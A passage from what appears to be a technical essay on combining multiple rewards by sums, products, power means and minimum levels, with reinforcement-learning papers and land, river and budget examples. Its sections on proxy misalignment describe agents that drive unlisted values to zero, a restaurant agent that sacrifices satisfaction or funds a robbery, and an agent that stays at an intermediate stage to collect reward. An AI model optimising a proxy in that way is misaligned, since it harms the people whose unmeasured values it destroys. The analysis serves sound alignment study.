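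The log-sigmoid protects a weak score more when the other scores are already good. The slope of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, the probability that the answer is *not* good. If one score is far below its reference, its slope is close to 1, so making up for a small loss in it takes about $1/(1 - \sigma(z_j))$ times as many points of another score $j$.

| Other score, relative to its reference | Its probability of being good | Points of it that make up for each point lost by the weak score | Largest loss it can ever make up for, in points |
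|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 1.01 | 5.01 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 149 | 0.007 |

When probabilities are near 1, the cap on them protects a neglected value. A probability of 0.953 can rise only to 1, which makes up for a cut of at most 4.7 percent in another probability. In any product, ceilings on the other values limit how far one value can fall without lowering the product. A developer who sets the references very high, hoping to be strict, leaves every probability far below its cap, and the objective then behaves much like a plain sum.

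*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* addresses the same weakness by penalizing low scores more heavily. In its main experiment, the paper leaves the helpfulness score unchanged, doubles the harmlessness score when it is below zero, and replaces a harmlessness score $r$ above zero with $\log(1 + r)$. Below zero, two points of helpfulness therefore make up for one point of harmlessness, however harmful the answer already is. The paper takes its inspiration from the Inada conditions in economics, which require the value of an extra unit to grow without limit as the level approaches zero. The doubled score does not meet this requirement because it is linear.

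The method still helped. When a larger model compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on a plain sum, the new model won 75 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness, excluding ties. Ties were common, though. The paper's other figures imply that the new model won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons, lost about a ninth and tied the rest.

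### Designing molecules with a geometric mean

*C-MORAL* reports exact success rates for different ways of merging scores. It trains language models to edit a molecule so that some properties improve while others stay the same. The properties include resemblance to known drugs, passage into the brain and toxicity to the heart. An edit succeeds only if every property that needed to improve does so by a set margin and every property that was already adequate stays within a tolerance.

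The paper adds the parts of its method one at a time. One version uses a geometric mean, and the other uses a smooth minimum, a formula that gives most weight to the lowest score.

| Stage | Success in the geometric-mean version (percent) | Success in the smooth-minimum version (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Training with an arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 9.5 |
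| Geometric mean or smooth minimum instead | 39.7 | 37.3 |
| Sigmoid scaling added | 48.9 | 47.0 |

Training with an arithmetic mean made the model worse than no reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the arithmetic mean, because a sum, unlike a product, depends on the units of the scores. One property has a required margin of 1.0 and the others 0.1 or 0.2, so it can easily dominate a sum without rescaling. The ablation has no run that combines an arithmetic mean with sigmoid scaling, which would have separated the two effects. Units probably do not explain the whole result, because the arithmetic mean did even worse in the smooth-minimum version, which puts every property on a common scale before merging.

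Sigmoid scaling gives a property that needs improvement a score of 0.5 when it reaches its target, and caps the score at 1. If the steepness is 5 divided by the required margin, a property that has not improved scores 0.0067, and one that overshoots its target by a full margin scores 0.993. Suppose four properties need improvement. A molecule that exactly reaches all four targets has a geometric mean of 0.5. A molecule that overshoots three targets by a full margin but does not improve on the fourth property has a geometric mean of 0.28 and an arithmetic mean of 0.75. The geometric mean clearly gives the better ranking here, because it places the molecule that reaches all four targets first.

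But if the fourth property improves by 60 percent of the required amount, the geometric mean is 0.58. This molecule fails the test, yet it gets a higher reward than the one that passes on every property.

The researchers apply a stricter standard than the reward when they test the model. The model writes 20 candidates for each starting molecule, and if any of them meet all the requirements, the selection procedure considers only those. The success rate is therefore the share of starting molecules for which at least one of the 20 candidates passes. This filter is a logical AND, and training with the geometric mean makes it more likely that at least one candidate passes. *OneTrans-GSR* also keeps its strictest rules out of the geometric mean, by blocking forbidden items while the system builds a list of recommendations.

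Even the best version fails for about half of the starting molecules, and the success rate does not show whether a failed attempt narrowly missed one target or completely ruined a property. *C-MORAL* plots individual properties during training for a five-property task. Some properties left their safe ranges in the runs that used the arithmetic mean, but they stayed within those ranges in the runs that used the geometric mean or the smooth minimum. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the geometric mean protects neglected properties, but it comes from a single task.

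### How close a geometric mean is to a minimum

*C-MORAL* justifies the geometric mean as a continuous approximation of a minimum, but the approximation is poor when one score is low. Four scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have a minimum of 0.1 but a geometric mean of 0.63. Five scores of 0.5 have a minimum and a geometric mean of 0.5, so the uneven set ranks higher by geometric mean but lower by minimum.

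*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the family of power means, in which a parameter $p$ controls how much the low scores count. The arithmetic mean has $p = 1$, the geometric mean has $p = 0$, and the minimum is the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity. For four scores of 1 and one of 0.1, the harmonic mean, with $p = -1$, is 0.36, and the mean with $p = -10$ is 0.12. So $p$ has to be well below zero before the mean is close to the minimum.

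The smooth minimum is closer to what the word suggests. For $n$ standardized scores $A_1, \dots, A_n$, it is

$$-\log \left( e^{-A_1} + \dots + e^{-A_n} \right)$$

The combined score that *C-MORAL* uses for training can never exceed the lowest individual score, so raising the other scores soon stops helping. But it can be as much as $\log n$ below the lowest of the $n$ scores, which leaves some room for gains in other scores to offset a lower minimum. For example, scores of (−1.5, 0.5, 0.5) give −1.74 and scores of (−1, −1, −1) give −2.10, so the first set ranks higher despite its lower minimum. Multiplying the scores by a large constant inside the formula would reduce this effect, but *C-MORAL*'s training formula has no such constant.

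The two versions performed about equally well. The table's results are for the Mistral model. With another model, Llama, the smooth minimum had a success rate of 43.4 percent on the same tasks, against 40.3 percent for the other version. Because the versions also standardize scores differently, these results don't show which merging formula is better.

### Sums and products compared directly

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm to train small language models on sums and on products of the same rewards.

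| Task and model | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (overall score) | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B (overall score) | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5-3B (overall score) | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| Calls to software tools, Qwen2.5-3B (percent in the right format) | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| Helpfulness on Alpaca questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| Harmlessness on Alpaca questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.49 | 3.48 |

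Neither rule is better in every case. The large gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes mostly from format on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The share of its answers in the required format rose from 37 to 77 percent under the sum, but only to 38 percent under the product. If correctness and format are both yes-or-no checks, a product gives no credit for the right format when the answer is wrong, as most answers to these questions were. That may be why the model didn't learn to use the format on GPQA. Under the same assumption, if every answer in a group failed at least one check, all of them would score zero and the algorithm would learn nothing from the group.

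For helpfulness and harmlessness, the two rules produced almost identical models. This is not very surprising, because if two scores stay close to 3 and 3.5, a small gain in one offsets a loss of about the same size in the other. The product then behaves like a sum with nearly equal weights, and differs greatly from that sum only when a score changes by a large percentage.

Liang and colleagues also trained models to call tools with one, two and three rewards, starting with correctness and then adding format and length. As the number of rewards grew, correctness fell clearly under the product. It stayed fairly stable under the sum, though format and length improved less. This pattern is consistent with each new factor reducing the penalty for a loss of correctness, but conflicts between the rewards could also produce it. Their own method, which trains a separate variant of the model for each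 reward and combines the variants when answering, outperformed both rules in most tests.

Two papers from 2025 found small differences between multiplying rewards and adding them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies a score for the quality of an answer by a score for how much it differs from the model's other answers. The product beat a sum on one test and did about equally well on two others. The paper justifies using the product by its simplicity, since it requires no rescaling or choice of weights. In *Self-Harmony*, which trains models on mathematical problems, a sum with matched weights reached similar final accuracy, and models trained with the product learned only slightly faster at the start.

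*APEX*, the paper on image generation, uses its "non-compensatory" product only to set the priority of each objective. It converts the priorities into weights and adds up the weighted scores. Its stability result limits each weight to about 7.4 times any other, so even an objective with a priority of zero has some weight. A high score on one objective can therefore make up for a low score on another.

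*APEX* reports each objective separately. It improved three of its four objectives compared with fixed weights, but its text-rendering accuracy was 0.83 rather than 0.88. This loss was modest, since both figures are well above the original model's 0.59.

### Averages over many answers

These rewards score one answer at a time, but training maximizes the average reward over many answers. A geometric-mean reward therefore multiplies scores only within each answer. A model that scores 1 on nine questions out of ten and 0 on the tenth averages 0.9, so it beats a model that scores 0.8 on every question.

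A product and its logarithm rank fixed outcomes identically, but their averages can rank varying outcomes differently. Suppose one model scores 0.5 every time and another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The second model has the higher average score, at 0.55, but the first has the higher average logarithm. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) gives an example of the same reversal in a sequence of decisions, where one action has the higher expected product and another has the higher expected sum of logarithms. The log-sigmoid method averages logarithms, so it penalizes an occasional very bad answer more heavily than *C-MORAL* does by averaging geometric means.

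Averages also make it hard to tell how much a neglected quality has suffered. The table of helpfulness and harmlessness scores gives an average for each quality, which would look the same whether all answers were mildly harmful or a few were extremely harmful. *C-MORAL*'s pass rate takes all of each result's properties into account but does not measure how bad the failures are. A direct test of protection would record each answer's lowest score and report how low it falls in, say, the worst 1 percent of answers. This test would still miss any quality that no reward measures.

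### Nash social welfare in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning system that makes a series of decisions can also multiply rewards totaled over time. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) maximize the expected Nash social welfare of several long-run rewards. With a product, unlike a sum, the best next action depends on past rewards. If a delivery robot has brought nine parcels to one village and one to another, the next parcel raises the product from 9 to 18 if it goes to the second village, but only to 10 if it goes to the first.

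Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy that even approximately maximizes Nash social welfare is computationally intractable in general, including in worlds small enough for a program to list every situation. But they also adapted a standard learning algorithm to take past rewards into account, and in their experiments it achieved higher Nash social welfare than methods based on weighted sums.

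*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the welfare a system loses while learning. For $n$ people and tasks of $H$ steps, the bound grows like $n H^{n+1}$, so it rises very quickly with the number of people. Some of this growth may only reflect the scale of the score, because if each person's total can reach $H$, the product of those totals can reach $H^n$.

The designer must also choose whether to multiply before or after averaging. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends scoring each run separately when the result of a single run matters most, and scoring the average totals when a system will run many times. Only scoring the average totals restores the guaranteed share from the budget case, because a system can choose between policies at random, as in the coin toss for the hat.

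For a language model, that guarantee could provide very little protection. Suppose every answer is either helpful and dangerous, scoring (1, 0) for helpfulness and safety, or a safe refusal, scoring (0, 1). The product of the two averages is highest when the model gives dangerous help on half of the questions and refuses the rest. Both averages are then 0.5, exactly what the guarantee requires.

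## Values left out of the product

Every protection described so far applies only to values that are factors in the product. Suppose 100 hectares of land can go to housing, farmland or woodland, and each value's level is the number of hectares it gets. If the objective includes only housing and farmland, with equal weights, the product is highest when each of them gets 50 hectares and woodland gets none.

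If people care about all three values and the right objective is their product, this outcome is worth zero. Using a product is meant to rule out that result, but here maximizing one leads to it. Even (1, 1, 98) would be better, with a true score of 98.

As long as some woodland is left, dividing it between housing and farmland raises both of their values. Maximizing any objective that rises when both listed values rise therefore leaves no woodland, whether the objective adds the two values, multiplies them or uses only the smaller one. The table shows what happens as the woodland shrinks and housing and farmland split the rest of the land equally.

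| Woodland | Housing and farmland, each | Product of the two listed values | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 400 | 24,000 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 37,037 |
| 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 20,250 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |

As woodland is cleared, the true score rises at first, because there was more woodland than in the best division of the land, and then falls while the listed product keeps rising. Clearing the last hectare raises the listed product by 2 percent and reduces the true score to zero.

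How much harm the omission does depends on what people really want. If they cared only about the total, (50, 50, 0) would be as good as any other division. An incomplete list does the most harm to people who had a good reason to multiply in the first place.

### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general form of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot, the paper's term for any AI agent. The state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. The person's true utility is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are scarce because a cost function, which also rises with each attribute, must stay below a fixed limit. The robot's objective, the proxy, covers only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually moves the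 world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is the sum of only the first two, ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16. It may pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility reaches its maximum of 20, but maximizing the proxy takes it on to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

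Their first theorem is that if the process settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. The proof is the woodland argument. If an omitted attribute were any higher, lowering it slightly would free resources for a listed one, and the proxy would rise.

The theorem requires a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in each listed attribute. A product does not quite qualify, because when one factor is zero, raising another changes nothing. But the proof requires the proxy to be strictly increasing only at the state where the process settles. If at least one feasible state has all the listed values above zero, the product is positive at its maximum, so every factor is positive there and raising any of them raises the product. The theorem's conclusion then holds for a product proxy too.

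Their second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Take any level of utility, and consider the states that satisfy the cost limit and have at least that much true utility. Suppose this set is always compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Then true utility ends up below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee fails for some proxy. (They say that the recommendation example meets the theorem's conditions, but a sum of squares stops rising with an attribute once the attribute is negative. With the proxy above, true utility in the example never ends below 14.1.)

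A true utility that is itself a product can't fall below zero, and Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, proves that any utility function with a lower limit fails the compactness condition. For a product this turns out to be a matter of how one writes the score. Let $y_i = \log x_i$, so that the attributes are the logarithms of the levels. For the land example, true utility and cost become

$$\log V = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad C = \sum_i e^{y_i} - 100$$

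Both are continuous and strictly increasing everywhere, and so is the logarithm of the shorter product used as the proxy. The set is also compact. No $y_i$ can exceed $\log 100$, so if one of them falls far enough, the others cannot rise enough to keep the score up. The second theorem therefore applies in full. As the smallest possible woodland approaches zero, the logarithm of the true score falls without limit, so the product itself goes to zero.

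### When the omission leaves people worse off than today

The second theorem depends on an omitted attribute being able to fall low enough, and Neth objects that in many cases it can't. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better than (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

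Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance to separate these cases. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, the first theorem implies that maximizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition doesn't require compactness. It depends only on how people rank outcomes, so taking logarithms doesn't affect it.

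If true utility is a product, Actual Balance is easy to satisfy. Suppose every value is above zero today and an omitted value can fall to zero. The final state is then worth zero, which is worse than today. For example, moving from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0) in happiness and beauty is a fall from 4 to 0 if the two are multiplied, but a small gain from 4 to 4.25 if they are added.

Omitting a value from the product does less damage if that value can't fall to zero. If a law reserves 10 hectares for woodland, maximizing the two-value product gives (45, 45, 10), with a true score of 20,250. This is better than (20, 20, 20), which scores 8,000, but worse than (40, 40, 20), which scores 32,000.

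These results all concern where optimization ends, and they don't show how soon the harm begins. Neth does point to Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 observed a similar rise and fall when they trained models against a simplified reward.

### Holding omitted values still, or changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze several remedies, one of which is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If there are 20 hectares of woodland and the robot keeps them, maximizing the two-value product divides the remaining 80 evenly. The result, (40, 40, 20), has 86 percent of the highest possible true score. With the woodland fixed, the true score is always 20 times the listed product, so ranking the remaining options by the listed product gives the correct order. But this remedy requires someone to protect things that are missing from the list, perhaps because nobody thought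 of them.

The person could also revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anybody can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for listed ones. The person then lists the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the true utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources needed to provide it. This guarantees an improvement as long as the state stays close to where it started. Once it moves further away, the person must revise the list. If the true objective is a product with equal weights, and all attributes take the same resources to provide, the most sensitive values are the scarcest.

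Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome if true utility is concave and the cost function is convex. At each step, the person lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. From (60, 30, 10), maximizing the product of housing and woodland would give (35, 30, 35). Maximizing the product of housing and farmland would then give (32.5, 32.5, 35), and further steps would approach an even three-way split.

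Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding strategy is to stop optimizing whenever things seem to be getting worse. In the land example, that would mean stopping soon after the woodland fell below 33 hectares. Neth acknowledges that harm can be delayed, so people may not notice it in time, and that something other than the optimization may have caused it.

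### A value hidden inside a total

A list of factors can look complete and still leave a value unprotected. Suppose a city has 200,000 dollars and scores its spending by multiplying health by culture, with equal weights. It measures culture as the number of concerts plus film screenings it funds. A concert costs 2,000 dollars and a screening costs 1,000. Half the budget goes to culture, initially for 30 concerts and 40 screenings. Maximizing the product changes this to 100 screenings and no concerts. The score rises because the culture factor goes from 70 to 100, even though the city no longer funds live music.

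Culture still gets its full share of the budget, but screenings can fully make up for concerts in the culture total. If a concert cost even 1 percent more than a screening, the city would drop every concert. The city might keep some concerts if it counted attendance and each extra screening drew a smaller audience, but the product would not guarantee concerts any particular share.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't cover this case, because the city's objective rises with the number of concerts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives of this kind, which include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. When the feasible set is bounded, each outcome at which no attribute can rise without another falling is the unique best one under *some* continuous objective that rises with every attribute.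 The worst such objective therefore leads to whichever of these outcomes people value least. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one possible objective, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and they point out that this doesn't make them likely to arise from training. A product that includes satisfaction as a separate factor isn't such an objective, because the outcome with no satisfaction would score zero. The city can also protect concerts by making them a separate factor. If health keeps its weight of 0.5 and concerts and screenings each get 0.25, the budget pays for 25 concerts and 50 screenings.

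But the number of concerts is also a total, and all the jazz could disappear from it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, notes that one value function can be split into attributes in many ways, including one attribute for each person, so there is no obvious point at which the list is detailed enough. The post also describes a more ordinary omission in the restaurant example, where an agent that cares only about meals and satisfaction might fund the robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

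### Tiny weights and zero weights

A value may also be on the list with a weight so small that it hardly counts. Under the budget-share rule, a weight of 0.1 gives woodland 10 of the 100 hectares, 0.01 gives it one, and 0.0001 gives it a hundredth of a hectare. If the three values deserve equal weights, the true scores of these allocations are 20,250, 2,450 and about 25. The share shrinks smoothly to nothing, with no particular weight at which protection stops, so checking that every weight is positive shows very little about whether each value is protected.

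A tiny weight protects a value much better than a zero weight in only one case, when the builder knows the minimum that value needs and counts only what exceeds it. Suppose woodland smaller than 5 hectares cannot survive, and the builder counts only the hectares above 5. Any positive weight then makes the product zero unless woodland gets more than 5 hectares. With a weight of 0.0001, it gets about 5.01 hectares. With a weight of zero, which removes the factor, it gets none.

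Kelly betting shows what a zero weight can do. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who divides all their money among the possible outcomes of an event, then does the same with whatever they have left at the next event. (This is J. L. Kelly, a different person from the Frank Kelly who studied networks.) Let $a_s$ be the fraction staked on outcome $s$, $\alpha_s$ the payout per dollar, and $W_s$ the number of times the outcome occurs in $N$ bets. Starting with $V_0$, the gambler ends with

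$$V_N = V_0 \prod_s (a_s \alpha_s)^{W_s}$$

In the long run each outcome occurs about as often as its probability implies, so the probabilities act as the weights. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler's money grows fastest when the share staked on each outcome equals its probability. These shares don't depend on the odds, just as the shares in the budget-share rule don't depend on prices.

Suppose there are three horses, and the gambler gives Alba a probability of 0.6, Bruno 0.4 and Comet zero. They stake 60 of their 100 dollars on Alba, 40 on Bruno and nothing on Comet. If Comet wins, the gambler loses everything and can never bet again. If Comet's real chance is 5 percent in every race, the gambler has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 races. If they had given Comet a probability of 0.001, they would have staked 10 cents on it. At a payout of 20 dollars per dollar staked, a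 win for Comet would have left them with 2 dollars, so they would have lost 98 percent of their money but could have kept betting.

Bayesian updating, which Garrabrant tentatively places in the same family as Kelly betting, has a similar problem. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

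The gambler at least discovers the mistake when Comet wins. When a value has zero weight in the product, the score keeps rising as that value disappears, so people have to notice the loss some other way.

### When an omitted value survives anyway

The first theorem assumes that every attribute uses up resources. If an omitted value uses none, maximizing the product gives no reason to destroy it or to protect it. Suppose a town maximizes the product of health and schooling, and a company offers it 100 dollars a year to advertise on a wall that has an old mural. Accepting the offer slightly increases what the town can spend on health and schooling, so the town paints over the mural, however much people love it.

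An omitted value is safer if it helps to produce a listed one. Suppose a farm divides 100 hectares among orchard, pasture and a wildflower meadow where wild bees live. Its objective multiplies fruit by milk and leaves out the bees. Milk is proportional to the area of pasture $p$, and fruit is proportional to the area of orchard $o$ times the fraction of blossoms that the bees pollinate. With $m$ hectares of meadow, let that fraction be $\sqrt{m/100}$. Apart from constants, the score is

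$$o \cdot p \cdot \sqrt{\frac{m}{100}}$$

The meadow now has an exponent of one half, although nobody listed it. The best division is 40 hectares of orchard, 40 of pasture and 20 of meadow, which scores about 716. The bees get the amount of land that makes them most useful for fruit. If people also valued the bees for their own sake and added the meadow as a third factor with equal weight, the meadow would get about 43 hectares.

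Suppose the farm can hire beehives that take up no land and pollinate 30 percent of the blossoms, but drive out the wild bees. Without a meadow, the farm can have 50 hectares each of orchard and pasture, for a score of 750. It therefore gives up its 20 hectares of meadow, even though the wild bees had been pollinating 45 percent of the blossoms. A substitute that works less well than an omitted value can still replace it if it frees enough resources.

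If the bees matter only for the fruit, listing them from the start does harm, because giving the meadow 43 hectares lowers the product of fruit and milk by a quarter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent maximizes its average reward over time. Reaching its final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn another. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at a useful stage along the way, the agent does best by staying at that stage forever instead of reaching the goal. Listing the bees does less damage on the farm, because fruit and milk are still factors in the product and keep their own shares of the land.

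## One choice under a sum, a product, a harmonic mean, a minimum and a product with minimum levels

Even when an objective includes every value that matters, its formula determines how much of a neglected value survives. Suppose a regional government must choose one of four plans for a river. It gives equal weight to salmon, counted in thousands, and electricity from the dams, measured in gigawatt-hours a year. The column headings show both levels for each plan.

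| Objective | A (50, 50) | B (1, 3,000) | C (20, 200) | D (5, 900) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 3,001 | 220 | 905 | B |
| Product | 2,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | D |
| Product of the amounts above 10 | 1,600 | ruled out | 1,900 | ruled out | C |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 2.0 | 36.4 | 9.9 | A |
| Minimum | 50 | 1 | 20 | 5 | A |

B has the highest sum because it has 2,950 more units of electricity than A and only 49 fewer units of salmon. B's product is lower than D's, since going from D to B cuts the salmon to a fifth and multiplies the electricity by only 3.3. But D also has a higher product than A, which has ten times as many salmon, because D has 18 times the electricity.

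If the government counts only what exceeds a minimum level of 10, B and D drop out. C then counts as (10, 190) and A as (40, 40). C wins because it has a quarter of A's counted salmon but 4.75 times its counted electricity.

The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, so a plan scores higher when that sum is smaller. For A the sum is 1/50 + 1/50, or 0.04. For C the salmon alone contribute 1/20, or 0.05, so no amount of electricity could make a plan with 20 thousand salmon score higher than A.

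The minimum depends only on the lower level, so it gives (50, 50) and (50, 3,000) the same score, although the second is plainly better. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) avoids such ties with leximax, a rule that maximizes the lowest level first, then the second lowest, and so on.

### The dividing line at the product

Apart from the version with minimum levels, all these objectives belong to the family of power means. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a parameter $r$, the power mean is

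$$M_r = \left( \sum_i w_i x_i^r \right)^{1/r}$$

As before, $r = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, $r = 0$ the geometric mean (as a limit, since the formula is undefined there), $r = -1$ the harmonic mean, and $r = -\infty$ the minimum. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this family to compare voting rules under different ideas of fairness. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a set of axioms by Cousins that only the weighted power means satisfy. Values of $r$ above 1 are of little interest here because they reward inequality. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that, for these values, moving welfare from a richer person to a poorer one always lowers the score.

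The percentage exchange rate shows why $r = 0$ is special. Chen and Hooker give the trade-off per unit for the equal-weight case, and converting it to percentages and adding weights gives the gain in value $j$ that makes up for a small 1 percent loss in value $i$:

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \left( \frac{x_i}{x_j} \right)^r$$

At $r = 0$, the rate does not depend on the levels. If $r$ is positive, the rate falls towards zero as $x_i$ shrinks, so an ever smaller percentage gain in another value offsets the same percentage loss in $x_i$. If $r$ is negative, the rate rises without limit as $x_i$ shrinks. At levels of (1, 100) with equal weights, the rate for the first value is 0.1 percent for $r = 1/2$, 1 percent for the product and 100 percent for the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean figure applies only to tiny losses, since no gain in the second value can make up for losing a whole 1 percent of the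 first.

When $r$ is above 0, other values can compensate even for a level of zero. A plan with no salmon and $y$ units of electricity scores $y/2$ under the arithmetic mean and beats A once $y$ exceeds 100. With $r = 1/2$, which corresponds to the average of square roots that Ravallion preferred to the HDI's product, $y$ must exceed 200. With $r = 0.1$, it must exceed 51,200.

Below $r = 0$, every value has a floor. For negative $r$, dropping all the terms of the sum except the $i$th makes the sum smaller and the mean larger. So $M_r$ is at most $(w_i x_i^r)^{1/r}$, which equals $x_i / w_i^{1/|r|}$. If some alternative has a score of $S$, the selected outcome must score at least $S$, and therefore

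$$x_i \ge w_i^{1/|r|} \cdot S$$

Plan A scores 50 under the harmonic mean with equal weights. A plan with 26 thousand salmon would need 650 units of electricity to match A, and a plan with 25.1 thousand would need 6,275. With 25 thousand salmon or fewer, no amount of electricity is enough. This floor holds however large the other values grow, whereas the product provides a floor only when the other values have ceilings.

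At $r = 0$ itself, only exact zero is ruled out. Any positive number of salmon will do if the electricity exceeds 2,500 divided by that number. (The means with negative $r$ rule out zero as well, since *Metric properties of homogeneous and spatially inhomogeneous F-divergences* (2019) sets them to zero whenever one of the two numbers is zero.)

*On the invariance equation for means of generalized power growth* (2023) contains the same division in a more abstract setting. As $x$ approaches zero, the mean of $x$ and 1 stays above a positive number if $r$ is positive and falls in proportion to $x$ if $r$ is negative. The geometric mean falls like $\sqrt{x}$, and the proof has to treat it separately. Economists call $1/(1-r)$ the elasticity of substitution, so $r = 0$ corresponds to an elasticity of 1, the threshold that determined how far capital could replace oil.

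The threshold is sharp, but crossing it slightly achieves almost nothing. The table gives the floors when all weights are equal and an alternative with every value at 50 is available.

| $r$ | Floor with 2 values | Floor with 10 values |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.000000005 |
| −0.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 25 | 5 |
| −2 | 35 | 16 |
| −10 | 47 | 40 |
| Minimum | 50 | 50 |

With ten values, $r = -0.1$ guarantees only five billionths of a unit, which is effectively no protection. Adding values also weakens the guarantee from the harmonic mean, but not the one from the minimum.

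Small changes in $r$ can still change which option is chosen. For the river, B wins when $r$ is between about 0.04 and 1, D (the product's choice) between about −0.02 and 0.04, C between about −0.36 and −0.02, and A below that. It would be hard to say in advance which value of $r$ matches how much a government cares about salmon. Chen and Hooker make this complaint about the whole family, since the parameter has no apparent meaning outside the formula. They prefer a rule whose parameter is a distance in the same units as the levels, and which gives priority to anyone within that distance of the worst-off.

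### Raising the zero point to the least acceptable level

A minimum level is easier to discuss, because a biologist may well have a view on how many salmon a river needs. Economists call the product with minimum levels the Stone–Geary utility function, and they use it to describe consumers who need a certain amount of food or shelter before anything else. With $m_i$ for the minimum level of value $i$, the score is

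$$V = \prod_i (x_i - m_i)^{w_i}$$

for outcomes in which every level is above its minimum. The builder has to exclude the other outcomes first, as in Nash bargaining.

When the values share a budget $B$ and a unit of value $i$ costs $p_i$, the money pays for all the minimum levels first. The rest follows the budget-share rule:

$$x_i = m_i + \frac{w_i}{p_i} \left( B - \sum_j p_j m_j \right)$$

One could also impose the minimum as a hard constraint and maximize the ordinary product of whatever is left. Suppose two equally weighted values share 100 dollars, the second costs 1 dollar per unit, and only the first has a minimum, of 10 units. The table gives the level of the first value under each rule as its price rises.

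| Price of the first value (dollars) | Plain product | Plain product with a hard constraint | Stone–Geary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 10 | 11.25 |

The hard constraint has no effect until the plain product would put the value below the minimum of 10, and then it holds the value at exactly 10. Stone–Geary keeps the value above the minimum at every price, because the first units above it add a great deal to the objective.

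For the river, a hard constraint of 10 on both values also leads to C, but it would give a different result from Stone–Geary if there were a fifth plan with levels (11, 500). That plan's plain product is 5,500, more than C's 4,000, so the government would choose it over C under the hard constraint. Its Stone–Geary score is 1 times 490, far below C's 1,900. A large enough gain in the other value can still make up for salmon being so close to the minimum, since a plan with levels (11, 2,000) scores 1,990 and beats C. If 11 thousand salmon are too few to survive a bad year, the government should have set the minimum higher.

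### Soft maximin

A minimum that excludes every plan below it is no help if all the plans are below it. An objective can instead keep scoring such plans and penalize each further shortfall more heavily. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that AI safety researchers should explore reinforcement learning with several objectives. They have developed formulas of this kind, which they describe as a soft form of maximin, the rule that maximizes the minimum. The one that did best in their tests transforms each level separately and adds up the results:

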